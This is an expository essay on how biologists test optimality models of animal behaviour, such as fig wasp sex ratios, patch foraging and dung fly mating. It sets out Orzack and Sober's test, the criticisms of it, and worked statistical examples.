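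One possible criterion is that the 95 percent confidence interval around the observed average includes the prediction. This interval is the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the sample. Suppose a biologist counts 400 young from pairs of mothers sharing a host and finds that 22 percent are male. If the sex of each is independent of the others, the interval runs from about 18 to 26 percent. It includes both the 25 percent that Hamilton's simple formula predicts for two mothers and the 21.4 percent predicted after correcting for wasp inheritance. With 4,000 young and the same percentage of males, the interval runs from 20.7 to 23.3 percent, so the simple formula fails and the corrected one passes. With 400,000 young, it runs from 21.9 to 22.1 percent, and both fail.

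A model can therefore pass because the sample is small, or fail because the sample is so large that it reveals a trivial error. The criterion should depend on how large an error would matter. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, notes that nobody had worked out how accurate a theory of feeding needs to be for ecologists to build models of whole populations on it. For a claim of optimality, a natural measure of error is the fitness an animal loses by departing from the prediction. A fig wasp that loses 1 percent of her fitness is close to the optimum, even if a large enough sample shows that she isn't exactly at it.

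The measured fit also depends on the choice of statistic. The chi-squared statistic squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each category, divides the square by the expected count, and adds up the results. Hamilton's formula predicts no sons for a mother alone in a patch, so the expected count is zero and a single son makes the statistic infinite. But without any sons, her daughters would have no mates.

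A biologist could instead calculate how strongly the predicted and observed sex ratios are correlated. This avoids dividing by zero but can be too lenient. The formula predicts 0, 25 and 37.5 percent sons for one, two and four mothers. Wasps that laid 5, 10 and 15 percent sons would have a perfect rank correlation with these predictions, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the numbers. Orzack and Sober offer no general solution, but they ask researchers to state which test they used so that others can apply it.

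### Why an accurate average is not enough

The second part of the test is to compare individuals, because the average can match the prediction even when individuals do not. This is the reason behind Orzack's objection to the fig wasp averages. Suppose starlings should stay 20 seconds in a patch, but half always stay 10 seconds and half always stay 30. Their average is exactly as predicted, but in the earlier example with 40 seconds of travel, the two groups gain 0.30 and 0.32 units per second respectively, while a bird that stayed 20 seconds would gain 0.33.

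Differences like these matter because selection should eliminate all but the best behavior. If several behaviors persist, something may be preventing this, such as the way animals inherit the trait. Orzack and Sober accept that biologists could dismiss some variation as unimportant, such as small differences in the number of bristles on a fly. But people who study foraging or sex ratios usually choose those traits because they strongly affect fitness, so variation in them is harder to dismiss.

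Researchers have to measure each individual several times to find out whether individuals consistently differ, because a bird that stayed 12 seconds on one visit might stay 28 on the next. With small insects, they can instead compare isofemale strains, each descended from a single female. Members of a strain are genetically similar, so a consistent difference between strains raised in the same conditions is probably inherited.

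When a model predicts a mixture of behaviors, Orzack and Sober require each individual to show the predicted mixture. A population of wasps could dig 60 percent of its burrows and take over the rest because every wasp digs 60 percent of the time, or because 60 percent of wasps always dig and the others never do. Orzack and Sober accept only the first case as optimal. They cite theoretical work which found that individuals using the mixture have an advantage in a finite population, where the overall proportions are rarely exactly at the stable point.

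Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, disagrees. He doesn't count a stable mixture of types produced by selection as evidence against the view that selection is the dominant cause. Fungus gnats support his position. In some species, some mothers have nearly all sons and others nearly all daughters. When males and females are equally common, both kinds of mother have the same number of grandchildren, so neither is making a mistake. Requiring individuals to be alike makes sense when one behavior is best whatever others do, but is harder to defend when several behaviors do equally well.

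### Digger wasps and Nasonia strains

Orzack and Sober reviewed hundreds of tests of optimality models, which they found by searching seven journals and following up published claims of quantitative agreement, including those in the book by Stephens and Krebs. Most studies compared only the direction of the prediction with an average of the observations. Others checked the numbers or compared individuals, but not both. Studies that rejected optimality had the same shortcomings as studies that accepted it. Only two sets of studies did everything the test requires.

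Jane Brockmann, Richard Dawkins and Alan Grafen studied the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female can dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. Either way, she stocks it with katydids, which are relatives of crickets, and will probably lay an egg there unless another female drives her out. She makes this choice about 12 times in a life of roughly six weeks. The researchers worked out the evolutionarily stable mixture of digging and entering and compared it with records of individual wasps.

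For a New Hampshire population of wasps, a comparison of predicted and observed behavior gave a chi-squared value of 0.608. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 44 percent of the time, so there was no reason to reject the model. Individual wasps also did not differ significantly in how often they dug and entered. Orzack and Sober concluded that these wasps' nesting behavior was optimal. The model did not fit a Michigan population of the same species.

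With so few decisions per wasp, it is hard to show that individuals are alike. Suppose half the wasps entered burrows 30 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time. In 12 decisions, the first group would average 3.6 entries and the second 6, but a wasp's count would often differ from its group's average by one or two by chance. A standard test on 20 such wasps would fail to detect the difference more often than not. Orzack and Sober acknowledge this problem. Measuring too few individuals makes them look more alike than they are, which favors the optimality model.

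The other set of studies, by Orzack and his colleagues, used 12 isofemale strains of *Nasonia vitripennis* from one population. They measured the sex ratios females produced when alone, when they recognized that a host already contained another wasp's eggs, and when they laid eggs alongside different numbers of other females. For all three behaviors, most strains followed the predicted trend but did not match the predicted values, and some strains fitted the predictions significantly better than others.

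For females laying in groups, the researchers used the rank correlation between the observed and optimal sex ratios. A perfect correlation is 1, but the confidence interval of an imperfect correlation can't include 1, so they asked whether it included 0.95. It did not for any of the 12 strains. A rank correlation compares only the order of the sex ratios, so a strain could have passed this test with the wrong values. The test may also be too strict. A mother who lays 20 eggs and has a 40 percent chance of producing a son each time will often have as few as 5 sons or as many as 11. If the researchers calculated the correlation from individual broods, this variation could keep it below 0.95 even for wasps whose average sex ratios were optimal.

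The differences between strains are harder to attribute to chance within broods. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was an important influence on these sex ratios but had not made them optimal. They thought genetic limits were the likely reason, though this was unproven. Selection might instead act on a combination of traits, only one of which the model considered. In that case, a revised model could show that the wasps are optimal, but only if it removed the differences in fit between strains and independent evidence supported its new assumptions.

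Orzack and Sober also thought existing data on humans came close to meeting their requirements. The numbers of men and women are about equal at the age when people start to reproduce, as Fisher's argument predicts, and comparisons of families had not found inherited differences in the sex ratio. But men produce equal numbers of sperm carrying X and Y chromosomes, which could give equal numbers of sons and daughters without any selection on the sex ratio. Orzack and Sober answered that more boys than girls are born, so the chromosomes alone may not explain the ratio. However, the surplus of boys could also arise if the sexes were equal at conception and more female embryos died.

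### Testing fifty traits

We can learn little from one optimal trait about how often selection produces optimal traits. Orzack and Sober therefore proposed that biologists apply their test to 40 or 50 traits and count how many are optimal. If 45 of 50 were, they would accept adaptationism, by which they meant the claim that selection suffices to explain most traits above the molecular level and that these traits are locally optimal. They suggested an "Adaptationism Project" to coordinate the work, a much cheaper counterpart to the Human Genome Project, and hoped to have an answer in about ten years.

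If the 50 traits were a random sample, 45 successes would suggest that between about 78 and 97 percent of all traits are optimal. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, argues that no such sample is possible because the population of traits is undefined. Biologists don't agree on how to divide an organism into traits, and they can't sample traits that nobody has identified. Sampling from the traits they have already studied would not help much, because a field that looks for good design will have studied a disproportionate number of well-designed traits.

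Zhang also objects to counting each result equally, because models can cover very different lengths of time. An optimality model of how some *E. coli* bacteria evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, during a long-running laboratory experiment, would cover no more than about two decades. A model of how coelacanths, a group of deep-sea fish, adapted their vision to dim light would cover about 200 million years. Giving longer periods more weight would not solve the problem unless selection had been equally strong throughout, which the models can't show.

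Zhang noted that biologists had still not carried out the proposal twenty-eight years later. Zhang doubts that they need to, because they can discover why a particular trait evolved without knowing how often selection produces optimal traits. This seems right, and it does not affect Orzack and Sober's advice about testing a single trait.

### Brandon and Rausher's objections

In *Testing adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (1996) criticized both the thesis and the method. One objection is that a model's result can depend on when the model starts. Suppose a trait has three variants, and chance eliminates the best while it is still rare. Selection then spreads the second best. Selection alone explains this outcome in a model that starts after the loss, but a model that starts earlier must also include drift. Such losses are common because a rare beneficial mutation's chance of surviving drift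 is about twice its advantage. A mutation that gives its carriers a 1 percent advantage disappears about 98 percent of the time.

Brandon and Rausher suggested starting from the point at which all the relevant variants exist in the lineage. Zhang accepts this for a single trait, and it fits optimality models, which compare a given set of options. But this starting point also narrows the conclusion. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, points out that the test can show why a trait beat the available variants but not why other variants were missing. A biologist interested in how development limits an animal's possible forms would still want to know that.

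They also argued that the test favors adaptationism, because it counts a selection model as a success when its predictions are accurate enough, even if a model without selection does just as well. Godfrey-Smith agrees. Orzack and Sober had written that more evidence is needed when rival explanations fit equally well, but he notes that they left this out of their main statement of the test.

A female digger wasp might enter a burrow whenever she comes across one, and otherwise dig. Every wasp in the area would then dig and enter in about the same proportions, even if selection had not adjusted them. Finding that individuals are alike would not exclude this possibility. Researchers would have to check whether this rule and the optimality model predict different proportions, perhaps by changing how many burrows the wasps can find.

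A later version of the test, described in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Orzack co-wrote, compares the selection-only model with one that adds other influences. This does not fully meet the objection, because the comparison still leaves out the simple model without selection, although the entry says elsewhere that good tests should include all the relevant rivals. Adding influences also makes a model more flexible, so it may fit better just by matching noise in the data. Godfrey-Smith would therefore compare models of similar complexity, some based on selection and others not, and see which predicts best.

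According to the Stanford entry, Brandon and Rausher's remaining objection was that local optimality and the importance of selection are separate claims, so biologists should not use optimality models to test the importance of selection. Orzack and Sober had already accepted part of this in 1994, when they wrote that selection can act alone without producing an optimum. This happens in Hamilton's wasps, where selection makes mothers lay more sons than would be best for the mothers as a group. A numerical match with an optimality model can therefore support both claims, but a mismatch does not show that anything other than selection was involved.

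In their 1996 reply, Orzack and Sober maintained, according to Zhang, that testing adaptationism is scientifically valuable. The objection about bias seems to me the most important for anyone testing a single model, and the easiest to act on, because researchers need only test a rival explanation as well. Brandon and Rausher themselves did not think the value of looking for adaptations depended on the outcome of the project.

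### What reviews of foraging studies found

Reviews of foraging research usually apply a less demanding standard, which is whether a particular model's predictions held up. In 2001 Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of the prey-choice model and found that it generally did well for animals whose food does not move, such as seeds or clams, and poorly for animals that hunt moving prey. Moving prey differ in how easily a predator finds and catches them, and these differences can determine what it eats regardless of which prey it would choose. The mealworms on the great tits' moving belt could not escape, so that experiment tested the model on the kind of prey for which it has tended to do best.

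Peter Nonacs reviewed tests of the marginal value theorem in the same year and found that animals tend to stay in patches longer than it predicts. He suggested that this is partly because animals must consider their energy reserves and the danger of being eaten as well as their rate of gain.

As with the fig wasps, small errors are informative when they tend to go in the same direction. If the theorem were right and animals were equally likely to stay slightly too long or leave slightly too early, the chance that ten out of ten species would stay too long is about one in a thousand. Ten such results together would show that the model is missing something, even if no single study found a significant misfit.

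Results also depend on what the reviewers count as success. The energy budget rule, for instance, looks much better supported if any shift in the predicted direction counts than if only a complete switch does. Foraging models have generally predicted directions better than numbers, so a reviewer who checks only the direction will report more successes.

### Estimating how close behavior is to the optimum

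Orzack and Sober's test classifies a behavior as optimal or not optimal, but a biologist may want to know how close to optimal it is. In 2021 Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this with Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each possibility and updates those probabilities using data. They developed their method for studying the nervous system, but it can also be applied to foraging.

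The method gives each possible behavior a starting weight proportional to e^(βU), where U is how well the behavior does the job and β is the strength of optimization. If β is zero, every behavior is equally likely. As β rises, the better behaviors become more likely, until nearly all the weight is on the best one. Biologists can then find the value of β that makes the observations most probable.

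Suppose birds can stay 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds in a patch, with travel taking 40 seconds as before. Let U be the long-run rate of gain, which is 0.300, 0.333, 0.321 and 0.300 for the four options. The starting weights for two values of β are:

| Stay | β = 0 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 25% | 3% |
| 20 s | 25% | 73% |
| 30 s | 25% | 22% |
| 40 s | 25% | 3% |

Suppose a biologist observes 12 birds, of which eight usually stay 20 seconds, three stay 30 and one stays 40. These observations are about 370 times more probable if β is 100 than if it is zero, which supports the idea that something has moved the birds' behavior toward the optimum, even though four birds miss it. The method also treats a stay of 30 seconds as a smaller error than a stay of 10, because the bird loses less by it. A test of whether each bird stayed exactly 20 seconds would count the two errors as equal.

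The result depends heavily on which options the biologist includes. If the biologist adds six bad ones, such as leaving after one second or staying for five minutes, the same observations favor optimization about 60,000 times more strongly, because a bird choosing at random would usually pick a bad one. The biologist therefore needs independent evidence about what the animals could plausibly have done, such as how the behavior varies in related species. A high β also doesn't show that selection was responsible, since learning or a simple physical limit could lead to the same behavior.

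## What to conclude when the prediction fails

In 1977 Richard Cowie published a test of the marginal value theorem on captive great tits. He hid mealworms in cups of sawdust on artificial trees and varied the travel time by fitting the cups with lids that were easy or hard to remove. The birds stayed longer at a cup when the next one took longer to get into, as the theorem predicts. But they stayed longer than Cowie had calculated they should.

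Cowie's first model counted only the energy the birds took in. He then subtracted the energy they spent traveling and searching, and the new predictions did not differ significantly from the data. *Optimal Foraging*, a textbook chapter, presents the second model as a far better match. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, treat the same experiment as an example of what not to do. They point out that Cowie had first assumed the difference between the energy spent traveling and searching was negligible. When the prediction failed, they argue, he should have measured both experimentally instead of accepting the improved fit and concluding that the birds foraged optimally.

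### Why a better fit was not enough

Travel costs lengthen the best stay because a bird that stays longer makes fewer trips. Let d be the extra energy that a second of traveling costs, compared with a second of searching. Only this difference matters, since a bird can't avoid a cost that it pays at the same rate whatever it is doing. The condition for leaving becomes

g'(t) = [g(t) − dT] / (T + t).

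When d is positive the right side is smaller, so the bird should wait until its current rate has fallen further.

In the earlier example, where the gain curve is 30t/(t + 10) and travel takes 40 seconds, the best stay without costs is 20 seconds. Suppose the birds stay 25. Rearranging the condition gives

d = 30(t² − 10T) / [T(t + 10)²],

so 25 seconds is optimal if d is 0.14 units per second. But, as with an unmeasured gain curve, some value of d fits any stay that is too long, so the fit alone can't show that travel costs are the reason.

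Other explanations fit too. The bird might miss its intended leaving time by 10 seconds, early or late equally often. Leaving too early loses more than leaving too late, so it would do best to aim for about 25 seconds. Or it might follow a fixed rule of leaving when its intake falls to a certain rate, one that suits a habitat where trips take 62 seconds. It would then stay 25 seconds wherever it is. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the experimenter lengthens the trips.

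| Explanation | Stay when travel takes 40 s | Stay when travel takes 90 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 s | 30 s |
| Traveling costs 0.14 units per second more than searching | 25 s | 48 s |
| Bird mistimes its departure by 10 s | 25 s | 34 s |
| Bird leaves at a fixed rate of intake | 25 s | 25 s |

Cowie did test his birds at more than one travel time, and a revised model that fits all the stays is better evidence than one that fits a single stay. But d is still an assumption. Someone could measure how much oxygen great tits use while flying and while digging in sawdust, and calculate d from that, without using the stays. If this were close to the value that makes the model fit, the travel-cost explanation would have passed a test it could easily have failed.

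### Checking the assumptions in order

A prediction comes from several assumptions, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Biologists usually start by checking the assumptions that are easiest to check and most often wrong. For each one, they need evidence other than the failed prediction.

Researchers should first recheck their measurements, both of the behavior and of the quantities used to predict it. Fig wasp mothers can seem to lay too few sons because more male than female larvae die before anyone counts them. In a patch-foraging model, a small error in the gain curve can shift the predicted best time to stay in a patch by several seconds. The best check is to measure the curve again by a different method.

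The next step is to check the model's constraints. The dung fly researchers set a good example by changing their assumption about where the sperm goes only after tissue studies had shown the actual route. In foraging models, the assumption most likely to need revising is that the animal knows everything about its habitat. Stephens notes that an animal may leave a patch because the food is running out, or because what it has found so far suggests that the patch was never any good. The marginal value theorem covers only the first reason. Eliassen (2009) points out that a forager that samples more patches to learn about them spends more time traveling and may abandon a good patch too soon. Models seldom include these drawbacks explicitly. A biologist who attributes a misfit to the animals' incomplete knowledge can test the idea by giving them more experience, or a visible sign of how rich each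 patch is, and seeing whether the misfit shrinks.

The biologist may also have left out an option the animal has. Thomas Caraco and a colleague modeled spiders that could either keep their web at one site or move regularly, regardless of how much they caught. Green showed that a spider could do much better by staying after a catch and moving after a failure. Suppose half of all sites yield prey on 80 percent of days and the other half on 20 percent. A spider that always stays or always moves catches prey on half of all days, on average. If moving takes no time or energy, a spider that moves only after a day without prey will spend 80 percent of its time at good sites and catch prey on 68 percent of days. A biologist who left this option out might conclude that a spider using it was making mistakes. The natural evidence for adding an option is field observation of what the species does.

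The currency is the next thing to check after the constraints and options. *To walk or to fly* (Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik 2001) compared currencies using starlings that could get food by walking, which is slow but takes little energy, or by flying, which is fast but takes more. The researchers set the amount of flying needed for one reward at 11 values. For each, they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds had no preference, then compared these points with the ones each currency predicted. Net rate predicted the choices best. But the birds foraged for only part of the time available, which none of the currencies explained. A currency can therefore predict how an animal chooses between two ways of feeding without predicting how it chooses between feeding and resting, perhaps because resting is safer.

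### Tests unlike the animal's usual world

An animal can also depart from the prediction because the test is unlike anything its ancestors met. In nature, few animals face a choice between two foods that give the same amount on average and differ only in how variable they are. Green doubts that such choices are realistic, and their lack of realism may be one reason the energy budget rule has a mixed record.

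In another kind of experiment that Stephens describes, an animal chooses between a small reward that comes quickly and a large one that comes later. The experimenter keeps the time from one choice to the next the same either way, so the animal would get the most food by always waiting for the large reward, yet animals often take the small one.

An animal that fails the prediction may be using a rule that works well elsewhere. Suppose a bird always picks the option that gives more food per second of waiting for its next food. It has just found 2 units of food, two seconds after arriving in a patch. If it stays, it will find the last 2 units in the patch after another 8 seconds, or 0.25 units per second. If it leaves, it must travel for 20 seconds and search for 2 to get its next 2 units, or 0.09 per second. Under the rule, it stays. This is also best in the long run, since a bird that stays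 gets 4 units every 30 seconds and a bird that leaves gets 2 every 22. If travel took only 3 seconds, the bird would leave, which would also be best in the long run. The rule always agrees with the long-run rate in stay-or-leave choices like this one.

In a laboratory, the same bird might be offered a choice once a minute between 2 units of food after 2 seconds and 4 units after 10 seconds. The small reward gives 1 unit per second of waiting and the large one gives 0.4, so the bird takes the small one and gets half as much food as it could. Stephens and Dack Anderson later proposed a similar explanation for blue jays' preferences.

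A rule of thumb is a simple decision rule that comes close to the optimum in the animal's usual environment. Selection can favor such a rule even though it sometimes fails badly, because mistakes in rare situations reduce fitness only slightly on average, as in the fig wasps. An animal that worked out the right answer every time would do better only if the extra time and brain tissue reduced its fitness less than the mistakes would.

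In 2013 Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau gave the name "behavioral gambit" to the assumption that an animal's psychology doesn't stop it from reaching the best behavior. The phenotypic gambit is the same assumption about genes. If selection shapes rules rather than individual actions, the behavioral gambit is safest in situations the species meets often. Stephens knew of only two exceptions to the trend that animals stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer. In one, travel time had no effect. In the other, it still had an effect in conditions where it should have had none, which is the kind of error a rule that usually works would produce.

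A biologist can explain a failed prediction by saying that the animal follows a rule that works in its normal conditions but not in the laboratory. This explanation can excuse any failure, because every laboratory is unnatural in some way. To support it, the biologist should name the rule and use it to predict mistakes that nobody has yet observed. If the explanation is right, the animals should also do better in a test closer to their normal conditions.

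### Why people stay too long

People also tend to overstay in patches. In the usual experiment, participants collect rewards that shrink with each attempt and decide when to give up and wait for a fresh patch. Nora Harhen and Aaron Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, suggested that people overstay because they don't know what kinds of patches there are.

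In Harhen and Bornstein's model, a person uses the rewards to work out how many types of patch the environment contains and which type the current one is. The less certain the person is, the less weight the model gives to rewards from future patches, which lowers the value of leaving. In the running example, a person who counted the habitat's average rate at 80 percent of its true value would stay about 24 seconds instead of 20. Harhen and Bornstein found that participants adjusted their stays to the richness of the environment, and to how it changed, in ways that fit the model.

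This revises a constraint by replacing full knowledge with limited knowledge, and the revision needs the same independent support as Cowie's travel costs. The experiment provides some, because the model predicts both that people should overstay and how overstaying should change from one environment to another. A more direct test would be to tell some participants exactly which types of patch exist and label each one. If they overstayed just as much, uncertainty could not be the main reason, and a simpler one, such as reluctance to leave a patch that is still yielding rewards, would look more likely. Even if the model passed, calling people "rational" would mean that they act rationally given their initial beliefs, not that they collect as much as they could.

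### When to stop revising

A biologist who keeps finding new constraints and currencies may never ask whether the trait is optimal at all. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story fails, biologists usually replace it with another and rarely suspect that they need a different kind of explanation. One of their examples was the zigzag edge where the two halves of some clam shells meet. Biologists had thought that it strengthened the shell, and later decided that it was a sieve for keeping out large particles. Gould and Lewontin objected that under this procedure a failure could never count against adaptation itself, because someone could always think of another story. They did not claim that the sieve story was false.

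John Maynard Smith had already given the standard defense in 1978. He argued that a biologist who tests an optimality model assumes that nature optimizes and tests only particular ideas about the currency, the constraints and the way the trait is inherited. *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (Parker and Maynard Smith, 1990) likewise treats the models as a way to learn what limits an adaptation, not to prove that selection produces optimal solutions. On this view, Cowie could legitimately assume that his birds were optimal and ask what they were optimal at, although he still had to show that his answer was right.

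Orzack and Sober reject this defense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think tests of optimality models can show whether adaptationism is true, so biologists should not assume the answer in advance. The prediction depends on both the currency and the assumption of optimality, and there is no reason to protect only optimality from the evidence.

The disagreement is partly about how well biologists can check everything else. Suppose a biologist is 90 percent sure of each of five things: the measurements, the constraints, the currency, the suitability of the test setting, and the optimality of the trait. Suppose too that these are independent and that the prediction fails if any of them is wrong. A failure then raises the probability that the trait is not optimal only from 10 to about 24 percent, because the fault could lie in any of the other four. In this case, Maynard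 Smith's practice of looking elsewhere first makes sense. But if independent checks had made the biologist 99 percent sure of each of the other four, the same failure would raise the probability to about 74 percent. Orzack and Sober are right that a test can count against optimality, but only after work that most studies never do.

At this point, a researcher needs positive evidence for a different explanation. Consistent inherited differences between individuals are one sign that selection has not yet brought a trait to its optimum. Comparing related species can also help, because if a quirk of development keeps a trait from its optimum, lineages without the quirk should be closer to it. Parker and Maynard Smith answered genetic objections by arguing that new mutations eventually remove such obstacles. The Stanford entry describes a possible compromise by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman. Over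 a short period, selection can only rearrange the gene variants a population already has, and may get stuck short of the optimum. Over a long period, new variants keep arriving and the population may reach the optimum if the environment stays the same for long enough. Fieldwork is needed to find out how often this happens.

### Eight reasons and a reply

Pierce and Ollason went much further than Gould and Lewontin. They listed eight objections in decreasing order of importance, and wrote that if nobody could refute them, biologists should abandon the work. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987) replied in the same issue with *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*. They thought most of the argument rested on misunderstandings of both optimization theory and scientific method, and agreed only with objections toward the end of the list.

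The first three objections are about what selection maximizes. Pierce and Ollason argued that selection would maximize an animal's feeding rate only if feeding were independent of its other activities and used separate parts of its body. But a bird eats more slowly while watching for hawks, and it uses its wings both to feed and to escape. One can safely say only that selection maximizes reproductive output, which explains nothing, because the fittest animals are by definition the ones that reproduce most. They also argued that evolution doesn't solve problems. The eye's function kept changing as it evolved, so there was never one fixed problem for it to solve. Finally, the optimum may move faster than a population can follow, the necessary gene variants may not exist, and an animal that has to learn the best behavior might never learn it.

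Stearns and Schmid-Hempel answered that "fitness" has an exact meaning within any particular model, and that every science has axioms that look circular on their own. Biologists keep such terms because they help make predictions. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel also accused Pierce and Ollason of attacking a straw man, arguing that modelers have a much more sophisticated idea of constraints than the critics allowed.

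The reply is stronger on these points. A model doesn't have to treat feeding as independent of avoiding hawks if it measures both by their effect on reproductive value, as McNamara and Houston did the year before the exchange. A model of the eye has to describe only the alternatives that selection has acted on recently, so the eye need not have had one function throughout its history. An animal may need infinite time to learn the exact optimum but very little to get close. The bird that used its own past average as a guide was within a tenth of a second of the best length of stay after two corrections. Real birds have noisier information, but an error too small to affect fitness is not evidence against the theory.

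Pierce and Ollason's next two objections are that nobody can test whether a behavior is optimal, or even what it is for. If a behavior doesn't fit one function, the biologist can look for another that it does fit. The biologist can also revise which features of the environment matter to the animal, since the only way to learn this is to watch what it does. Maynard Smith had defended studies of foraging by saying that they assume optimality. Pierce and Ollason replied that, if so, no such study can be evidence for it.

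That last point is correct, and Orzack and Sober later accepted the same premise, but they concluded that biologists should test optimality, whereas Pierce and Ollason had concluded that biologists can't. The charge of circularity is weaker. It applies when a biologist uses one set of observations both to choose the function and to confirm it, but not to a study like Kacelnik's, where the experimenter set the gain curve himself. A researcher can find out what an animal perceives from its behavior without using the behavior that the model is meant to predict. For example, a researcher can establish whether a great tit can tell two kinds of prey apart by training it to choose between them for a reward. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel's complaint about scientific method seems fair here, because every science relies on other assumptions to test its theories and checks those assumptions separately.

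The remaining objections are about the tests biologists had done. Pierce and Ollason noted that some experiments broke the assumptions of the model they were testing, for instance by using animals that search systematically to test a model of random search. Others tested predictions that rival models also make. Researchers looked for agreement, which is easier to find in poor data, and when they didn't find it they added assumptions until they did. Pierce and Ollason compared this to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to preserve the belief that the planets go around the earth. The circles made the predictions very accurate, but the belief was still wrong. Pierce and Ollason said they knew of no published test that gave an optimal foraging model unequivocal support, and they dismissed the argument that the theory at least inspires research as "simply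 an excuse for failure".

Stearns and Schmid-Hempel accepted that there were problems in the analysis of foraging behavior, and the record partly supports the critics. Stephens and Krebs found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits in 125 studies, even though they took the researchers' own interpretations at face value. But about 64 percent of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions, which leaves about 45 that were. If all 11 fits came from those, the success rate was roughly one in four, which is still poor.

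Pierce and Ollason's standard was also too strict. It treats every misfit as a refutation of the whole theory, but a large enough sample will reveal a misfit in any model. They gave no weight to partial successes such as the trend toward longer stays after longer trips, which has held almost everywhere anyone has looked for it. But they were right about Cowie's study. Their remedy was to measure the costs and then see whether the model still fits, and a defender of optimality models can accept that without giving up anything else.

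## What to conclude when the prediction succeeds

Suppose someone had measured how much energy Cowie's great tits spent on traveling, put the figure into his model, and found that the model still predicted how long the birds stayed in each patch. This would be good evidence that selection shaped the birds to maximize their net rate of energy gain, but it would not show this by itself, because other explanations might predict the same stays.

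Millstein describes Baum and Donoghue's way of weighing such evidence, which divides the likelihood that a trait would have evolved through selection for a proposed role by the likelihood that it would have evolved without such selection. The same kind of ratio works for a single fit. Suppose a close match has a 60 percent chance of occurring if birds maximize their net rate, and a 3 percent chance if they stay longer only because they are tired. The ratio is 20, so the match is strong evidence for rate maximization over tiredness. If another explanation also gives the match a 60 percent chance, the ratio is 1 and the match doesn't help to choose between that explanation and rate maximization.

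### A different currency

The marginal value theorem predicts that a male dung fly should copulate for about 42 minutes if he maximizes the eggs he fertilizes per minute. A critic might think that he instead maximizes the eggs he gains from this female minus a fixed loss for each minute of mating, perhaps because mating pairs are easy to catch. He should then stop when another minute would gain him less than he loses. If he loses the equivalent of 0.47 percent of a female's eggs each minute, he should also stop after 42 minutes.

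The two currencies give different predictions when the time a male spends searching and guarding changes. The table uses the gain curve from the earlier calculation.

| Searching and guarding | Best copulation, eggs per minute | Best copulation, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 24 min | 42 min |
| 120 min | 39 min | 42 min |
| 155 min | 42 min | 42 min |
| 200 min | 45 min | 42 min |
| 400 min | 55 min | 42 min |

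For search times between 120 and 200 minutes, the predictions differ by only about 3 minutes. If individual copulations varied with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a researcher would need around 80 matings to have a good chance of detecting that difference. At 30 minutes, the predictions are 18 minutes apart, so a handful of matings would be enough. The experiment should therefore supply females so quickly that males spend very little time searching. When Parker and his colleagues altered the flies' mating opportunities, copulation times changed as the theorem predicted, which is evidence against a fixed cost.

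The extreme should still be one the animals sometimes meet. In conditions entirely new to the species, both models might fail because the flies follow a rule of thumb that doesn't work there.

### A model without selection

A successful prediction can also fail to distinguish selection from chance. Orzack and Sober cite John Gillespie, who showed in 1977 that a model with selection and a neutral model, without selection, have the same sampling distribution. Both models therefore assign the same probability to every result a researcher could get by sampling the population. Baum and Donoghue's ratio would be 1 for any sample, however large, so even a perfect match with the selection model would not show that selection had acted.

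When two models fit the same sample, the researcher needs a different kind of observation to tell them apart. Gillespie's paper concerned gene variants in a randomly changing environment. If changes in the weather favor one variant and then another, the same variants should become more or less common together in separate populations that experience the same weather. If only chance is involved, the variants should change independently in each population. Tracking several populations over time could therefore separate the two models, which no single sample could do.

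### Learning

A close fit doesn't show whether an animal inherited its behavior or learned it. Eliassen notes that the classic patch models often don't explain how a forager reaches the optimum. The starlings at Kacelnik's dispenser must have learned something, since their ancestors never collected mealworms from a machine. Selection may have shaped their ability to learn, but that would be a much broader adaptation than a rule for leaving patches.

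A researcher could test inexperienced animals to find out whether the behavior is inherited or learned. An animal with an inherited rule should respond correctly to a poor patch almost at once, while a learner should start badly and improve. In some species, learning is an unlikely explanation. A fig wasp mother, for example, often dies inside the fig before her sons and daughters mate, so she can't learn from experience which proportion of sons gives her the most grandchildren.

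### An earlier origin

Orzack and Sober accept that a trait that is optimal now may have reached that state in a different environment or in an ancestral species. Suppose a fly lays its eggs in mushrooms, usually sharing each mushroom with one other mother, and has 25 percent sons, as Hamilton's simple formula predicts. If its ancestors lived on fruit and already had 25 percent sons, life in mushrooms did not produce the ratio. Selection may be maintaining the ratio, but that would not explain how it arose.

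If related species that still live on fruit also have 25 percent sons, the bias probably came before the move to mushrooms. If they have equal numbers of sons and daughters, it probably evolved with the move or after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general requirement that the order in which a lineage acquired its traits must be consistent with the adaptive explanation.

### Errors that cancel

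Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, repeats a warning from Gould and Lewontin that a mistaken assumption in a model can hide the fact that a trait is not optimal. In the patch example with 40 seconds of travel, the best stay is 20 seconds. Suppose the birds always stay 8 seconds too long, and a biologist mismeasures the gain curve, thinking a bird needs 20 seconds to get half the food when it needs 10. The model then predicts a stay of 28 seconds, which matches what the birds do. The error in the curve offsets the birds' departure from the optimum, so the biologist wrongly concludes that the birds are optimal.

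The errors would not cancel at other travel times. With trips of 10 seconds, the model would predict a stay of 14 seconds and the birds would stay 18. With trips of 90 seconds, the model would predict 42 seconds and the birds would stay 38. Testing the model over a range of conditions therefore helps protect against this kind of accidental match.

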